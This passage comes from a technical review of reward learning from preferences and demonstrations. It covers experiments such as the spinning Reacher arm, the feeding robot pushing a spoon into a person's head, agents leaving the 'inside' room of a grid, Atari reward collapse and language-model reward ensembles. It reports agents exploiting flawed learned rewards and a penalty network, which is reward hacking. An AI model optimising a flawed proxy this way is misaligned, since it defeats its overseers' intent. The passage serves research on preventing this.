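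Their experiment with a modified Reacher is a cleaner test of the idea, because the missing information was plainly about the reward. They used synthetic labels on five pairs of demonstrations, none of which went near a certain red region, so the sampled weights for that region ranged from −1 to 1. In new attempts, the region sometimes lay between the arm and its target. The best-fitting reward, used by the standard method, and the average reward, used by Bayesian REX, both happened to give the region a positive weight. Out of 200 steps, the arm trained with the standard method spent 28.4 in the region and 16.8 at the target, while the Bayesian REX arm spent 13.5 in the region and 94.5 at the target. The PG-BROIL arm spent 1.7 in the region and 102 at the target. There were only three training runs, and the results varied widely.

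### Rewards missing from the sample

Hedging protects the robot only against rewards in its collection. If the true reward belongs to a group with a total probability of 5 per cent, 20 independent samples will miss the whole group 36 per cent of the time. Drawing more samples would make this unlikely, with little extra computation.

Caution would not help if the features left out something the person cares about. TrashBot's designers knew the task and supplied a feature for each thing that mattered. Without the trash feature, every sampled reward would depend only on white and gray, so even the most cautious robot would earn no reward for picking up trash.

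Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) studied this problem with a robot arm in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*. In one example, a person pushes the arm down to keep a cup close to the table, but the robot's possible objectives don't include distance from the table. Methods that track uncertainty still fail, because they assume that one of the available objectives is right. In their approach, the robot also estimates how well its best explanations fit the person's input, and learns less from input that none of them explains. They acknowledge that a wrong set of objectives may still explain a few corrections fairly well. With only three rankings, a poor fit would be especially hard to notice.

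Theoretical guarantees for cautious agents have a similar condition. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) proves that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably avoid causing unprecedented events, but the proof relies on an assumption about the set of world-models the agent considers.

### What caution costs

In the three-reward example, policy A is better than B under two of the three rewards, so a robot that chooses B will usually earn less reward than it would with A. Brown, Niekum and Petrik give the example of a self-driving car that considers only the worst case and never merges onto a busy highway. When Javed and colleagues gave more weight to the worst cases in a navigation task, the average return fell. With $\lambda = 0$, training became unstable, and the policy did worse on both average return and CVaR than the policy trained with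 $\lambda = 0.2$.

The right amount of caution is also hard to choose in advance. The TrashBot result is for the best $\lambda$ the researchers tried, which they could identify because they could count the trash. Someone who can't measure success would have to guess. In a separate set of 100 attempts in the paper's appendix, PG-BROIL collected 9.2 pieces of trash but took 2.0 gray steps, more than the standard method's 1.2. Its advantage therefore looks solid for collecting trash but less so for avoiding gray.

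Researchers now apply the same idea to language models. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts an uncertainty penalty from each reply's score before choosing the best of several replies. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive several such rules from one formula:

$$-\beta \log\big(\text{average of } e^{-r/\beta}\big)$$

Here $r$ is the reward from each model in the ensemble and $\beta$ controls how cautious the measure is. For policy A's returns of 10, 8 and −6, the formula gives a value close to the average, 4, when $\beta$ is very large, 1.3 when $\beta$ is 10, and close to the minimum, −6, when $\beta$ is near zero. Javed and colleagues had tried this measure in place of CVaR, with similar results. Hahami and colleagues cite evidence that using the minimum can work worse than using the average when the ensemble is small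 or its members make similar errors.

Brown and colleagues tested Bayesian REX on Atari games and found that caution can both help and mislead. They ranked 12 demonstrations by the true game score, sampled reward functions, and calculated each policy's average return and its fifth percentile, the return it falls below in only 5 per cent of the samples. In Beam Rider, a policy that did nothing had the highest average, 102.5, because the learned reward functions gave a small reward for every step survived. Its fifth percentile, −1,557, exposed the problem.

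In Breakout, the fifth percentile was 1.0 for a policy that never released the ball and −370 for a policy that scored 401 points, so a cautious choice would have been to do nothing. The best demonstration had scored only 32, so the rankings didn't cover the parts of the game that the successful policy reached. Brown and colleagues then added one attempt by each policy to the rankings, placing the successful one above all the demonstrations and the idle one below them. The fifth percentile rose to 289 for the successful policy and fell to −13.5 for the idle one.

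## An arm that spins instead of reaching

TrashBot's learned rewards were bound to be uncertain because they rested on only three comparisons. For Reacher, Tien and colleagues fitted a reward model to 52,326 comparisons, all answered correctly. The model predicted 96.6 per cent of held-out comparisons correctly, but the arm they trained on it folded up and spun, and rarely reached the target. They use the term "reward misidentification" for cases like this, where a reward model predicts new comparisons well but yields a bad policy when an agent maximises it.

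In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used comparisons to train an agent that did nearly as well on Reacher as one trained on the true reward. But they collected comparisons throughout training and removed the penalty on torque, whereas Tien and colleagues collected all their comparisons before training and kept the penalty.

A program made all the comparisons. The researchers first trained an expert agent on the true reward, then degraded its behaviour by replacing 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 per cent of its actions with random ones. This produced 324 attempts of 50 steps each, and the program compared all 52,326 possible pairs by their true return. A neural network learned a reward from these comparisons, and a new agent trained on that reward for a million steps. The held-out comparisons were 1,770 pairs from 60 further attempts.

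In one of the study's tasks, a simulated robot feeds a person with a spoon, and in another it scratches an itch on a person's arm. The table gives the results with the largest data set, averaged over three runs.

| | Reacher | Feeding | Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out comparisons predicted correctly | 96.6% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| Success, agent trained on the learned reward | 10% | 60% | 1% |
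| Success, agent trained on the true reward | 83% | 99% | 97% |
| Learned reward's score for the first agent | 45.0 | 277.2 | 16.6 |
| Learned reward's score for the second agent | 3.4 | 124.0 | 10.3 |

More data helped the feeding robot, whose success rate rose from 6 per cent with 780 comparisons to 44 per cent with 7,140 and 60 per cent with 52,326. But the arm's average true return was −13.3, −11.9 and −42.7 with the same three amounts, compared with −5.6 for an arm trained on the true reward. The arm and its targets all lie within about 0.2 units of the base, so the tip is never much more than 0.4 units from the target, and the distance penalty can total at most about 20 over 50 steps. At least half of the −42.7 must therefore come from the penalty on torque.

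In the last two rows of the table, the learned reward is 3.4 for the arm that reaches its target and 45.0 for the spinning arm. This rules out weak training as the cause of the spinning, because a better algorithm would still have scored higher by spinning than by reaching.

The same test had the opposite result for Half Cheetah, a running robot. With the largest data set, the agent trained on the learned reward scored 191 under that reward, while the agent trained on the true reward scored 816. The first agent ran badly because of a fault in its training, and Tien and colleagues expect that more careful training on the same learned reward would have worked. They suggest that Half Cheetah's true reward was easier to learn because it depends almost entirely on forward speed, which is one of the model's inputs.

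### Two rewards that fit the same data

The dot that walked left past its target and never stopped also had an accurate reward model. Its comparisons all came from the right of the target, where −0.5 × distance and −0.5 × position are equal, so the distance model and the position model have the same held-out accuracy. Which one the network learns depends on its initial weights and on which shapes it fits most easily, and a straight line is probably easier to fit than one that bends at the target.

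Random actions will sometimes carry the dot past the target, but comparisons between whole attempts may still not expose the error. Suppose one attempt visits 3, 2, 1, 0, −1 and another visits 3, 3, 2, 2, 1. The distance model gives them returns of −3.5 and −5.5, and the position model gives −2.5 and −5.5, so both rank the first attempt higher. The data can distinguish the models only if they include pairs in which the overshoot determines which is better, such as 1, 0, 0 against 1, 0, −1. The distance model ranks the first of these higher, while the position model prefers the second.

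The feeding robot overshot its target in much the same way. Its inputs include the signed difference between the spoon and mouth positions along each of three axes. Along one axis, the learned reward kept rising as the spoon moved towards the mouth and beyond it, so the simulated robot moved its arm into the person's head and then behind it. A correct reward would have started falling once the spoon passed the mouth.

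### Tracing the spin to its cause

Tien and colleagues found these slopes with gradient maps. They passed one of the trained agent's attempts through the reward network and calculated how much the reward would change if each input rose slightly at each time step. They also recorded how widely each input varied during the attempt, because even a small slope can change the reward a lot if the agent can push the input far.

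In Reacher, the map showed a slight positive slope for the angular velocity of both joints. The true reward doesn't depend on velocity, but velocity and true reward were weakly correlated in the training data. The learned reward also increased with the torque at the second joint at nearly every step, although the true reward penalises torque.

Some made-up numbers show how a weak correlation can dominate a learned reward. Suppose the learned reward is minus the distance plus 0.02 × speed, and speeds in the comparison data never exceed 5. Speed then adds at most 0.1 per step, while distance can subtract up to 0.4, so the model will rank most attempts correctly. But an arm that spins at a speed of 50 gains 1.0 per step, which is more than it could gain by reaching the goal.

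To measure how far an agent had moved from the comparison data, the researchers trained a second network to tell apart state–action pairs from two sources, the comparison data ($p$) and the agent's training ($q$). The network's outputs give an estimate of

$$D \;=\; \text{average over } p \text{ of } \log\frac{p}{q} \;+\; \text{average over } q \text{ of } \log\frac{q}{p}$$

This is the symmetric Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Measuring it confirmed that the learned reward had led the arm to states the comparisons didn't cover, in which the arm was spinning very fast.

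### What made the learned rewards worse

The Reacher reward model had 13 inputs, but the true reward used only five of them, which were three for the difference between fingertip and target and two for the torques. The other eight gave the model more chances to learn coincidental patterns, and removing them generally improved the agent's performance. In an earlier version of the study, a linear reward model received only features that matched terms of the true reward. With just 2,000 comparisons, the feeding robot succeeded 99.7 per cent of the time and the scratching robot 90.7 per cent. Adding the raw observations back made the results worse, even though they gave the model more information.

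Removing irrelevant inputs didn't help the feeding robot in the later experiments. Its main error came from the signed difference between spoon and mouth, which the true reward does use.

Performance improved steadily with network size only for the feeding robot, and only with the largest data set. For Reacher, performance with the largest data set rose at first as the network grew, then fell below that of the smallest network. With 780 comparisons, larger networks did worse.

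The researchers tried four imperfect simulated raters. One made random errors according to the Bradley–Terry model, one gave slightly less weight to earlier rewards, one skipped pairs in which both attempts were bad, and one gave the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time. With all four, test accuracy stayed high while the agents' performance fell sharply. Test accuracy with the Bradley–Terry rater and the one that skipped bad pairs was at least as high as with the perfect rater.

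The result for random errors is surprising because the fitting formula assumes errors of this kind. Skalse and colleagues proved that with unlimited comparisons such errors would help to determine the reward. In one of Tien and colleagues' experiments, fewer than 3 per cent of the answers were wrong, yet adding data seemed to make the agent worse. The theorem covers all possible segments, whereas the experiment used comparisons of a few hundred attempts from one family of policies.

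When the feeding robot's reward model could not observe the food, the robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food. It succeeded 4 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent when the reward model received everything the true reward depends on. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded 99 per cent of the time without observing the food, so only the reward model needed this information. The 97 per cent is well above the 60 per cent in the main results, so the two experiments evidently differed in other ways too, and their figures can't safely be compared with each other.

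The scratching robot failed even with all the relevant inputs. A successful scratch requires contact at the right place, a limited force and enough movement since the last contact, and the network didn't learn this combination. Performance rose sharply when the researchers added an input that recorded whether a scratch had occurred.

They also compared the learned rewards with the true one using EPIC, which measures the distance between two reward functions while ignoring differences in scale and certain other changes that don't affect the best policy. A distance of 0 means the rewards are equivalent on the chosen states.

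| Reward model | Distance on the comparison data | Distance on states the agent visited |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller network | 0.233 | 0.598 |
| Larger network | 0.210 | 0.707 |
| Perfect answers | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Random errors in the answers | 0.136 | 0.164 |
| All causes visible | 0.165 | 0.309 |
| Some causes hidden | 0.684 | 0.699 |

In the first two pairs of rows, the reward that looks better on the comparison data is worse in the states the agent visits. The reward learned with hidden causes is the exception. It is already far from the true reward on the comparison data, so a check there would have caught the problem.

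The KL divergence was a less consistent guide. Random errors raised it from 4.7 to 13.2 for feeding but slightly lowered it for Reacher with the largest data set. Removing irrelevant inputs lowered it from 18.7 to 8.6 for scratching but raised it from 4.7 to 7.0 for feeding.

Two remedies failed. The first subtracted a penalty from the reward for moving away from the comparison data, using the network that told the two sources apart. The agent exploited that network too, and performance got worse. In the second, the researchers repeatedly took ten attempts by the latest agent, added comparisons of them to the data, and continued training both the reward model and the agent. After 50 rounds, test error was very low, but the policy was still poor. They describe this test as preliminary, and it started from a reward model that had already learned the wrong reward, so it's weak evidence against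 collecting comparisons during training.

### What held-out accuracy is worth

Most of the test pairs were easy, which makes the figure of 96.6 per cent less impressive than it sounds. If the 60 test attempts were spread evenly over the six levels of randomness, 1,500 of the 1,770 pairs joined attempts from different levels. If less random attempts also always had higher returns, a model that could detect only how random the movements were, and guessed within each level, would be right 92 per cent of the time without any information about the target. Real returns overlap between levels, so such a model would do worse than this, but much of the 96.6 per cent could still come from detecting randomness rather than from learning the task.

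The number of comparisons also overstates how much information they contain. If attempt A beats B and B beats C, comparing A with C adds nothing. A complete ranking of 324 attempts contains about 2,240 bits of information, so the 52,326 comparisons can't contain more.

A model that can't rank the attempts it has data on is unlikely to train a good agent, so low accuracy is still a useful warning. High accuracy shows only that the model can rank attempts like those in the test set. In the experiments with imperfect raters, some models with 99.5 per cent validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than models that had trained on less data and reached 98.5 per cent.

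### Scoring a reward by its agreement with people

Held-out accuracy has a close relative in the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC), which Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed as a way to judge a reward function without training an agent on it. A person ranks some trajectories, the reward function ranks the same trajectories by return, and the coefficient measures how well the rankings agree:

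$$\text{TAC} \;=\; \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs that have the same order in the person's ranking and the reward's ranking, and $Q$ is the number that have opposite orders. $X_0$ is the number of pairs that tie only under the reward, and $Y_0$ is the number that tie only for the person. The result ranges from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

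In one of their examples, a reward gives a safe drive 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A gamble with a 90 per cent chance of a safe drive and a 10 per cent chance of a crash is worth 4 on average, so the reward ranks it above staying parked. Most people would rather stay parked. The two rankings of these four options (safe drive, gamble, parked car and crash) agree on five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

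Without ties, the coefficient is twice the accuracy minus 1, so the reward that made the arm spin would score 0.93 on Tien and colleagues' test pairs, with the program's answers in place of a person's. Muslimani and colleagues anticipated this kind of problem, warning that trajectories from one region of states can hide misalignment in others. They recommend ranking qualitatively different behaviours, such as those of agents partly trained on different rewards.

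In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether the coefficient helps people write rewards by hand. Eleven reinforcement-learning practitioners chose eight weights for Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. One author had compared 148 pairs of clips from agents trained on different rewards, and the participants watched 15 of these pairs. All of them could see the return their weights gave each clip, and six also saw the coefficient.

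The researchers then trained agents on each participant's final weights. Agents trained on weights from the group that saw the coefficient landed on the pad 63 per cent of the time on average, against 20 per cent for the others. That group also reported a lower workload, 2.8 against 4.1 on a seven-point scale. The difference in landings has a p-value of 0.04, but this matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test on the same results gives about 0.08.

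| Coefficient of the final weights | Landings on the pad | Participant saw the coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 0% | No |
| 0.41 | 0% | No |
| 0.42 | 0% | Yes |
| 0.61 | 0% | No |
| 0.62 | 100% | Yes |
| 0.64 | 99% | No |
| 0.68 | 0% | No |
| 0.73 | 17% | Yes |
| 0.75 | 60% | Yes |
| 0.76 | 100% | Yes |
| 0.81 | 99% | Yes |

A low coefficient reliably predicted a poor result, but scores between 0.6 and 0.75 did little to predict whether the lander would land. The participants who scored 0.62 and 0.68 chose very similar weights, with the same values for distance, leg contact, crashes and safe landings. The one whose agent never landed also penalized engine use and put a larger penalty on tilting. The engine penalty may have led the lander to save fuel instead of slowing down, though nobody tested this.

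The participant with a coefficient of 0.73 rewarded only safe landings. This reward puts most clips in a sensible order, but an untrained lander hardly ever lands safely, so it has almost nothing to learn from. The reward was therefore better for ranking clips than for training, a difference the coefficient doesn't measure.

### Training a reward model to agree

Participants adjusted their weights more than 40 times on average, so Muslimani and colleagues also had a program learn the reward by maximising the coefficient. The coefficient itself changes in jumps as pairs switch order, which gives gradient descent no slope to follow. Their Soft-TAC loss replaces the jumps with a smooth curve:

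$$L \;=\; 1 - \text{average of } y \tanh\!\big(\alpha\,[\hat R(A) - \hat R(B)]\big)$$

The label $y$ is 1 if the person prefers $A$ and −1 if they prefer $B$, and $\alpha$ sets how steep the curve is. As $\alpha$ grows, the average approaches the coefficient for data without ties.

Soft-TAC differs from cross-entropy mainly in how it treats answers that the model gets badly wrong. Suppose the model gives the preferred clip a return 5 lower than the other clip's. The slope of the loss with respect to the difference in returns has magnitude 0.993 with cross-entropy, but 0.0002 with Soft-TAC and $\alpha = 1$, so the answer has almost no effect on the fit. This is useful if the answer was a slip, and works much like the 2017 allowance for random answers. It is harmful if the answer was right, because the answer then does little to correct the model.

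The paper proves that, for very large $\alpha$ and error-free answers, the rewards that minimise this loss are exactly those that reproduce every answer. It also proves that mistakes don't move the minimum if each answer is more likely right than wrong and some available reward fits all the correct answers. Neither result rules out misidentification, because more than one reward can reproduce every answer. If the dot always stays to the right of its target, for example, distance and signed position both do, so both minimise the loss.

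In Lunar Lander, agents trained on Soft-TAC rewards landed on the pad 70 per cent of the time, and agents trained on cross-entropy rewards did so 50 per cent of the time, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.29). All the learned rewards had coefficients of at least 0.80. The game's own reward had a coefficient of only 0.62, yet agents trained on it landed every time. Part of the reason may be that the expert's answers depended on more than landing. For example, the expert preferred a quick crash to a long hover followed by a crash.

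The 2026 paper also returned to Reacher, this time with human ratings from *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026). Seven people had each rated about 159 clips of full 50-step attempts, taken from the training of an agent on the true reward. Their instructions ranked slow, controlled movement above fast, unstable movement, and listed excessive speed among the worst behaviours. Muslimani and colleagues turned each person's ratings into about 9,900 comparisons and fitted a separate set of neural networks for each person.

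The arms trained on these rewards had an average true return of −23.3 with Soft-TAC and −30.6 with cross-entropy (p = 0.055), compared with −3.5 for arms trained on the true reward. The clips that people rated averaged −13.3, so the trained arms did worse than the average clip in their training data, even though much of that data showed an agent that was still learning. For one rater, the Soft-TAC average was −48.4, lower than the return of the worst clip in the data (−45.0).

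This looks a lot like Tien and colleagues' result, except that people made the comparisons instead of a program. The returns alone don't show whether these arms spun, or whether the learned rewards would have scored a good arm below these arms. Warning raters about speed evidently wasn't enough to produce a good reward. The clips may have contained too few fast arms for the warning to matter.

The ranked clips in these experiments never came from an agent trained on the reward under test. Adding such clips can change the score greatly. Suppose Tien and colleagues had added ten attempts by the spinning arm to their 60 test attempts, and the learned reward had ranked all ten above the others while the true reward ranked them below. The 600 new pairs between spinning and other attempts would all count as errors. Accuracy would fall from 96.6 to 72 per cent, and the coefficient from 0.93 to 0.44.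 But getting such clips requires training an agent on the reward first, which the coefficient was meant to make unnecessary.

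## Two rooms: a learned reward that fails to train a second agent

Tien and colleagues finished the spinning arm's reward model before they began training the arm. Usually, comparisons keep arriving while the agent learns, and the agent can end up behaving well even though its reward model is wrong about much of the task. Relearning tests for this by freezing the reward model, training a new agent on it from scratch, and scoring that agent by the true reward. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied relearning in several simulated tasks and found that the new agent often did much worse than the original.

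Training is easier for the first agent. If its reward model overvalues a state, the agent goes there, clips of the visit appear in the next comparisons, and refitting the model lowers the value. The agent also starts each round from its current policy, so the reward model only needs to be accurate for states near the ones that policy visits. A new agent starts with random movements. It may pass through states that the first agent stopped visiting early in training, and no new comparisons correct the reward for the states it reaches.

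Even in the loop, the correction works only for overestimated rewards. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that behaviour with underestimated rewards disappears from the comparison data. An agent that wrongly avoids a good state produces no clips of it, so the mistake can last. They also warn that the result of any test that trains an agent on a reward depends on the training algorithm and its settings.

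### The room that the first agent avoided

McKinney and colleagues built a 20 × 20 grid with a wall across the middle and a doorway two squares wide. The agent earns reward for staying in one room, which they call the inside. True rewards across the grid range from −1 to 10. While the first agent trained for 500,000 steps, a program compared 2,500 pairs of 30-step segments, making random errors that followed the Bradley–Terry model.

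Those segments contain 150,000 positions, an average of 375 per square, which would be plenty if the agent had visited the squares evenly. But it typically stayed inside, and the comparisons often covered the outside room poorly.

The reward model was a small neural network with a separate input for each square, set to 1 for the square the agent is on and 0 for the rest, so it had no information about which squares are neighbours. If a square never appears in a comparison, the weights attached to its input keep their random starting values. The network still gives that square a reward, but the size of the reward is arbitrary because it depends on those random weights.

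For the second agent, the researchers calculated a nearly optimal policy for the frozen reward instead of training one by trial and error, so a failure can't come from poor exploration or too little training.

McKinney and colleagues repeated the experiment 20 times. With a single reward model, some second agents did much better than the first agents that had helped to produce their rewards, and almost as many did much worse, earning close to nothing. McKinney and colleagues attribute the bad results to reward models that accidentally assigned high rewards in the outside room, which drew the second agents through the doorway. When they used the average of five reward models, built much like the 2017 ensemble, every second agent did at least as well as its first agent. The first agents performed about the same with five models as with one, so their performance alone would not have shown the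 benefit of using five.

### Why averaging helps

Some invented numbers show how averaging works. Suppose the first agent never visited 50 of the outside squares, and a single reward model gives each of them a random value from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of the 50 will be about 2.2. The model has also learned, correctly, that every inside square is worth 1.5. The best plan under this reward is to walk to the highest-valued outside square and stay there. Even with a discount of 1 per cent per step, a walk of 20 steps only reduces 2.2 to about 1.8, which is still more than 1.5.

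Averaging five models that started from different random weights leaves the value of the inside squares at 1.5, because all five learned it from the comparisons. Outside, their errors are unrelated and partly cancel, which divides the standard deviation by √5. The highest of the 50 outside averages is about 1.0, so the best plan is to stay inside.

These are typical values, and individual results vary by chance. At least one outside square exceeds 1.5 in about 97 per cent of single models, compared with 2 per cent of five-model averages. The single models in the real experiment did better than this, since many of the second agents trained on them succeeded.

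Averaging works less well if the models make the same mistakes. If half of the variance were common to all five models, the highest average would be about 1.7, and the agent would leave the room again. McKinney and colleagues' network was probably close to the best case for averaging, because it had a separate input for each square and so could generalize little from one room to the other. A network that receives the agent's position as a number generalizes more to positions it hasn't seen. If five of these networks learned only from comparisons to the right of the dot's target, they might all fit the same straight line, and their average would send the dot past the target too.

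Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove a related result for language models in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*. As more reward models are averaged, the result of training on their average approaches the result of training on the average of every reward model that the fitting procedure could produce. The gap shrinks with the square root of the number of models. But adding models doesn't help if that overall average is wrong. In the experiments in *Helping or Herding?* (2023), ensembles reduced reward hacking, especially when their members came from separate pretraining runs, but some kinds of hacking remained because all the members had similar errors.

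### A running robot whose second agent got worse

McKinney and colleagues also tested Half Cheetah, the running robot. Each run used 2,000 synthetic comparisons of 50-step segments, collected over 50 rounds. They varied how long the first agent trained between rounds, from 20,000 to 160,000 steps. For each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five new agents on each.

Longer training between rounds made the first agents better and the second agents worse. Someone who chose a reward by its first agent's success would have picked the settings that were worst for the second agent.

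The researchers suggest that the comparison data cause the failure. In one of the longest runs, nearly all the segments had a high true reward, because the robot was already running well when most of them were recorded. In a short run, the segments ranged more evenly from bad to good. A reward model fitted mostly to good running may learn to distinguish it from slightly better running, but it gets little information about how a stumbling robot should improve, and a new agent starts by stumbling. One way to test this hypothesis would be to replace some comparisons in a long run with comparisons of clumsy movement and see whether the second agents perform better.

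If the hypothesis is right, the Half Cheetah robot failed for a different reason than the agent in the two rooms. In the two rooms, the best policy under the frozen reward was a bad one. In Half Cheetah, the frozen reward may be highest for good running and still give an untrained agent no useful guidance. Scoring both agents with the frozen reward, as Tien and colleagues did, could distinguish the two cases.

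The effect of longer training didn't appear in a 10 × 10 grid where the agent starts in one corner and earns a reward of 10 for reaching another. As training increased, the first and second agents both improved and then levelled off, with the second slightly ahead. The learned reward moved further from the true one after 400,000 steps, as measured by EPIC, but this didn't noticeably hurt the second agent.

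McKinney and colleagues think a small grid leaves little room for the two agents to perform differently. Either the first agent finds the best policy for its learned reward in every round, and a second agent can only match it, or it explores too little and reward learning fails completely. A simpler reason may also be that the second agent's policy in the grid is calculated rather than trained, so it never goes through an early stage of poor performance in which it would need guidance.

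### Frozen rewards in a maze and in Atari games

An earlier experiment with a goal-reaching task also suggests that coverage matters. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) used a maze where a point must move around a wall to reach a goal. They learned rewards by several methods, froze them and trained nine new agents on each reward.

| Reward | Agent trained alongside the reward | New agents |
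|---|---|---|
| True reward | – | −5.2 |
| Learned from synthetic comparisons | – | −5.6 |
| Adversarial method, states only | −5.4 | −27.3 |
| Adversarial method, states and actions | −5.1 | −30.7 |

The figures are average true returns. The adversarial method is a form of inverse reinforcement learning that trains a reward and an agent together. The reward is trained to distinguish the agent's behaviour from an expert's. The method's agents did well, but its rewards were useless for training new ones. The comparison-based reward trained new agents almost as well as the true reward did, though it had the advantage of five million steps of labelled behaviour, far more than people could compare. The methods also learned from different kinds of data, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of coverage. It does show that relearning can fail even when the reward wasn't learned from comparisons.

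Gleave and colleagues also planted a false goal. They copied the true reward but made it higher near one remote spot, on the far side of the wall from the agent's start, than at the goal. New agents trained on this reward averaged −30.4. Yet its EPIC distance from the true reward was below 0.001 on an expert's movements and 0.017 on random ones. On random movements, the comparison-based reward that had trained good agents was further from the true reward, at 0.069. The false-goal reward's distance rose to 0.397 on a mixture of expert and random movements, which often got around the wall and then strayed from the goal. The false goal is a deliberate version of the accidental values in the outside room, and a test on ordinary behaviour can easily miss it.

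The failure also occurs in larger tasks. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine games with up to 6,800 comparisons, most of them synthetic. Most of their set-ups also used expert demonstrations. They then froze the reward model from the most successful run on each game and trained a new agent on it for 50 million steps. The new agent did not do significantly better on any game than the agents trained alongside the reward model, even though a finished reward model ought to make learning easier. It did much worse on Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, which are hard to explore.

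In those three games, the predicted reward rose dramatically while the game score collapsed. The agents were getting better at maximising the learned reward, so the problem was the reward, as in the two rooms. During ordinary training, Ibarz and colleagues saw only temporary failures like this, and they attribute the recoveries to corrections from new comparisons. The frozen rewards all came from successful runs, yet a third of them failed badly. The experiment used one frozen reward per game, so it can't show how often such rewards fail.

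### Low average error and bad policies

Fluri and colleagues prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a small error on the training data doesn't rule out such failures. They measure error as the average gap between the learned and true rewards over the steps in the data, as a fraction of the true reward's range. If every possible step has some chance of appearing in the data, a small enough error guarantees that optimising the learned reward produces a good policy. But for any fixed error above zero, there are data distributions under which a reward model can stay within that error and still have an optimal policy that does badly under the true reward.

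The proof of the second result constructs a reward from a bad policy whose steps make up less than 1 per cent of the data. This reward is the highest possible on each of those steps and equals the true reward everywhere else. The two rewards differ by at most the full reward range on less than 1 per cent of the steps, so the average error is below 1 per cent of that range. Under the constructed reward, the bad policy gets the highest possible reward at every step, so no other policy can beat it.

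The guarantee in the first result is hard to use in practice. If one outside square supplies one step in 10,000, an error as large as the full reward range on that square adds only 0.0001 of the range to the average error. To guarantee that the square's reward is off by no more than a tenth of the range, the average error would have to be below 0.00001 of the range. The second result shows only that a misleading reward model exists, not that fitting will find it. The experiments with the two rooms and the Atari games show that ordinary fitting sometimes finds such a model.

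A common defence is regularisation, which subtracts a penalty when the trained policy departs from a reference policy, usually the starting policy. Fluri and colleagues show that similar failures can still occur with regularisation. The learned reward for the bad behaviour must be high enough to outweigh the penalty, so the behaviour must be rarer in the data for the average error to stay small.

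*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example for language models. Bad outputs have a true score of −1 but a positive learned score, and good outputs score 0 on both. If 1 per cent of the original model's outputs are bad and their learned score is +1, the mean squared error on that model's outputs is only 0.04. Training multiplies the probability of each output by $e^{\beta \times \text{learned score}}$ and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1, where a larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. The share of bad outputs rises to 7 per cent when $\beta$ is 2, 60 per cent when it is 5, and 99.6 per cent when it is 10.

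Dandapanthula and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage:

$$\text{loss} \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{2} \times \text{coverage factor} \times \text{error}$$

The loss is measured in true score minus the penalty, and the error is the variance of the gap between the true and learned scores on the labelled data. The coverage factor is the largest ratio between how often an output appears after training and how often it appears in the labelled data, allowing for models trained on any mixture of the learned and true scores. With $\beta = 5$ and labels drawn from the original model, the factor is 60 and the error is 0.04, so the loss is at most about 5.9. The actual loss is about 1.0, so the bound is loose, but it shows why a small error can be harmful when it affects an output that training makes much more common.

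Regularisation is still useful. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that choosing the option with the highest fitted reward can lead to a poor choice however many comparisons there are. In one problem with four options, the average loss never falls below 0.1. For example, an option that appears in only one comparison, against the best option, has a 27 per cent chance of winning it even if its true reward is 1 lower. If it wins, the fit may rank it first, and thousands of comparisons among the other options wouldn't correct this.

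Zhu and colleagues show that a pessimistic rule, which lowers the estimate for options with little data, avoids the problem if the data cover the best option well enough. They regard the penalty for departing from the original policy as a practical substitute for this rule. In the two rooms, such a penalty could keep a second agent inside if its reference policy already stayed there. The penalty would help much less if the reference policy moved at random.

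### Keeping the policy and discarding the reward

If the first agent behaves well, one could keep its policy and delete the reward model. McKinney and colleagues accept this when the policy only has to work adequately in the environment where it trained. But they argue that a method used this way has learned a policy from comparisons, with the reward serving only as a training aid.

The distinction matters when the task changes. Gleave and colleagues moved the wall in their maze, and policies from the original maze ran into it. New agents trained in the changed maze on the comparison-based reward averaged a return of −5.0, compared with −6.6 for agents trained on the true reward. A developer might also want to reuse the learned reward with a different network or a better algorithm, without collecting the comparisons again.

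Keeping the policy has limits even when the task does not change. If the agent keeps training on the frozen reward, new comparisons no longer correct that reward, and the agent may eventually find the same accidental values that mislead a second agent. The first agent's behaviour is also untested in places it rarely visits. Its success inside would be little evidence that it could find its way back if it were placed in the outside room.

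A developer who wants only a policy could skip the reward model and adjust the policy directly to make the preferred segments more likely. Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) say in *PAWS* that these direct methods struggle when comparisons are scarce, as they usually are when people provide them. So a reward model may be worth fitting even if the developer plans to delete it afterwards.

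## A goal near a trap: asking about behaviour the training data lack

In the two rooms, arbitrary values led some second agents outside. A person could easily have corrected those values if the program had asked about going there. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) presents a method for asking people about such behaviour before any agent has tried it.

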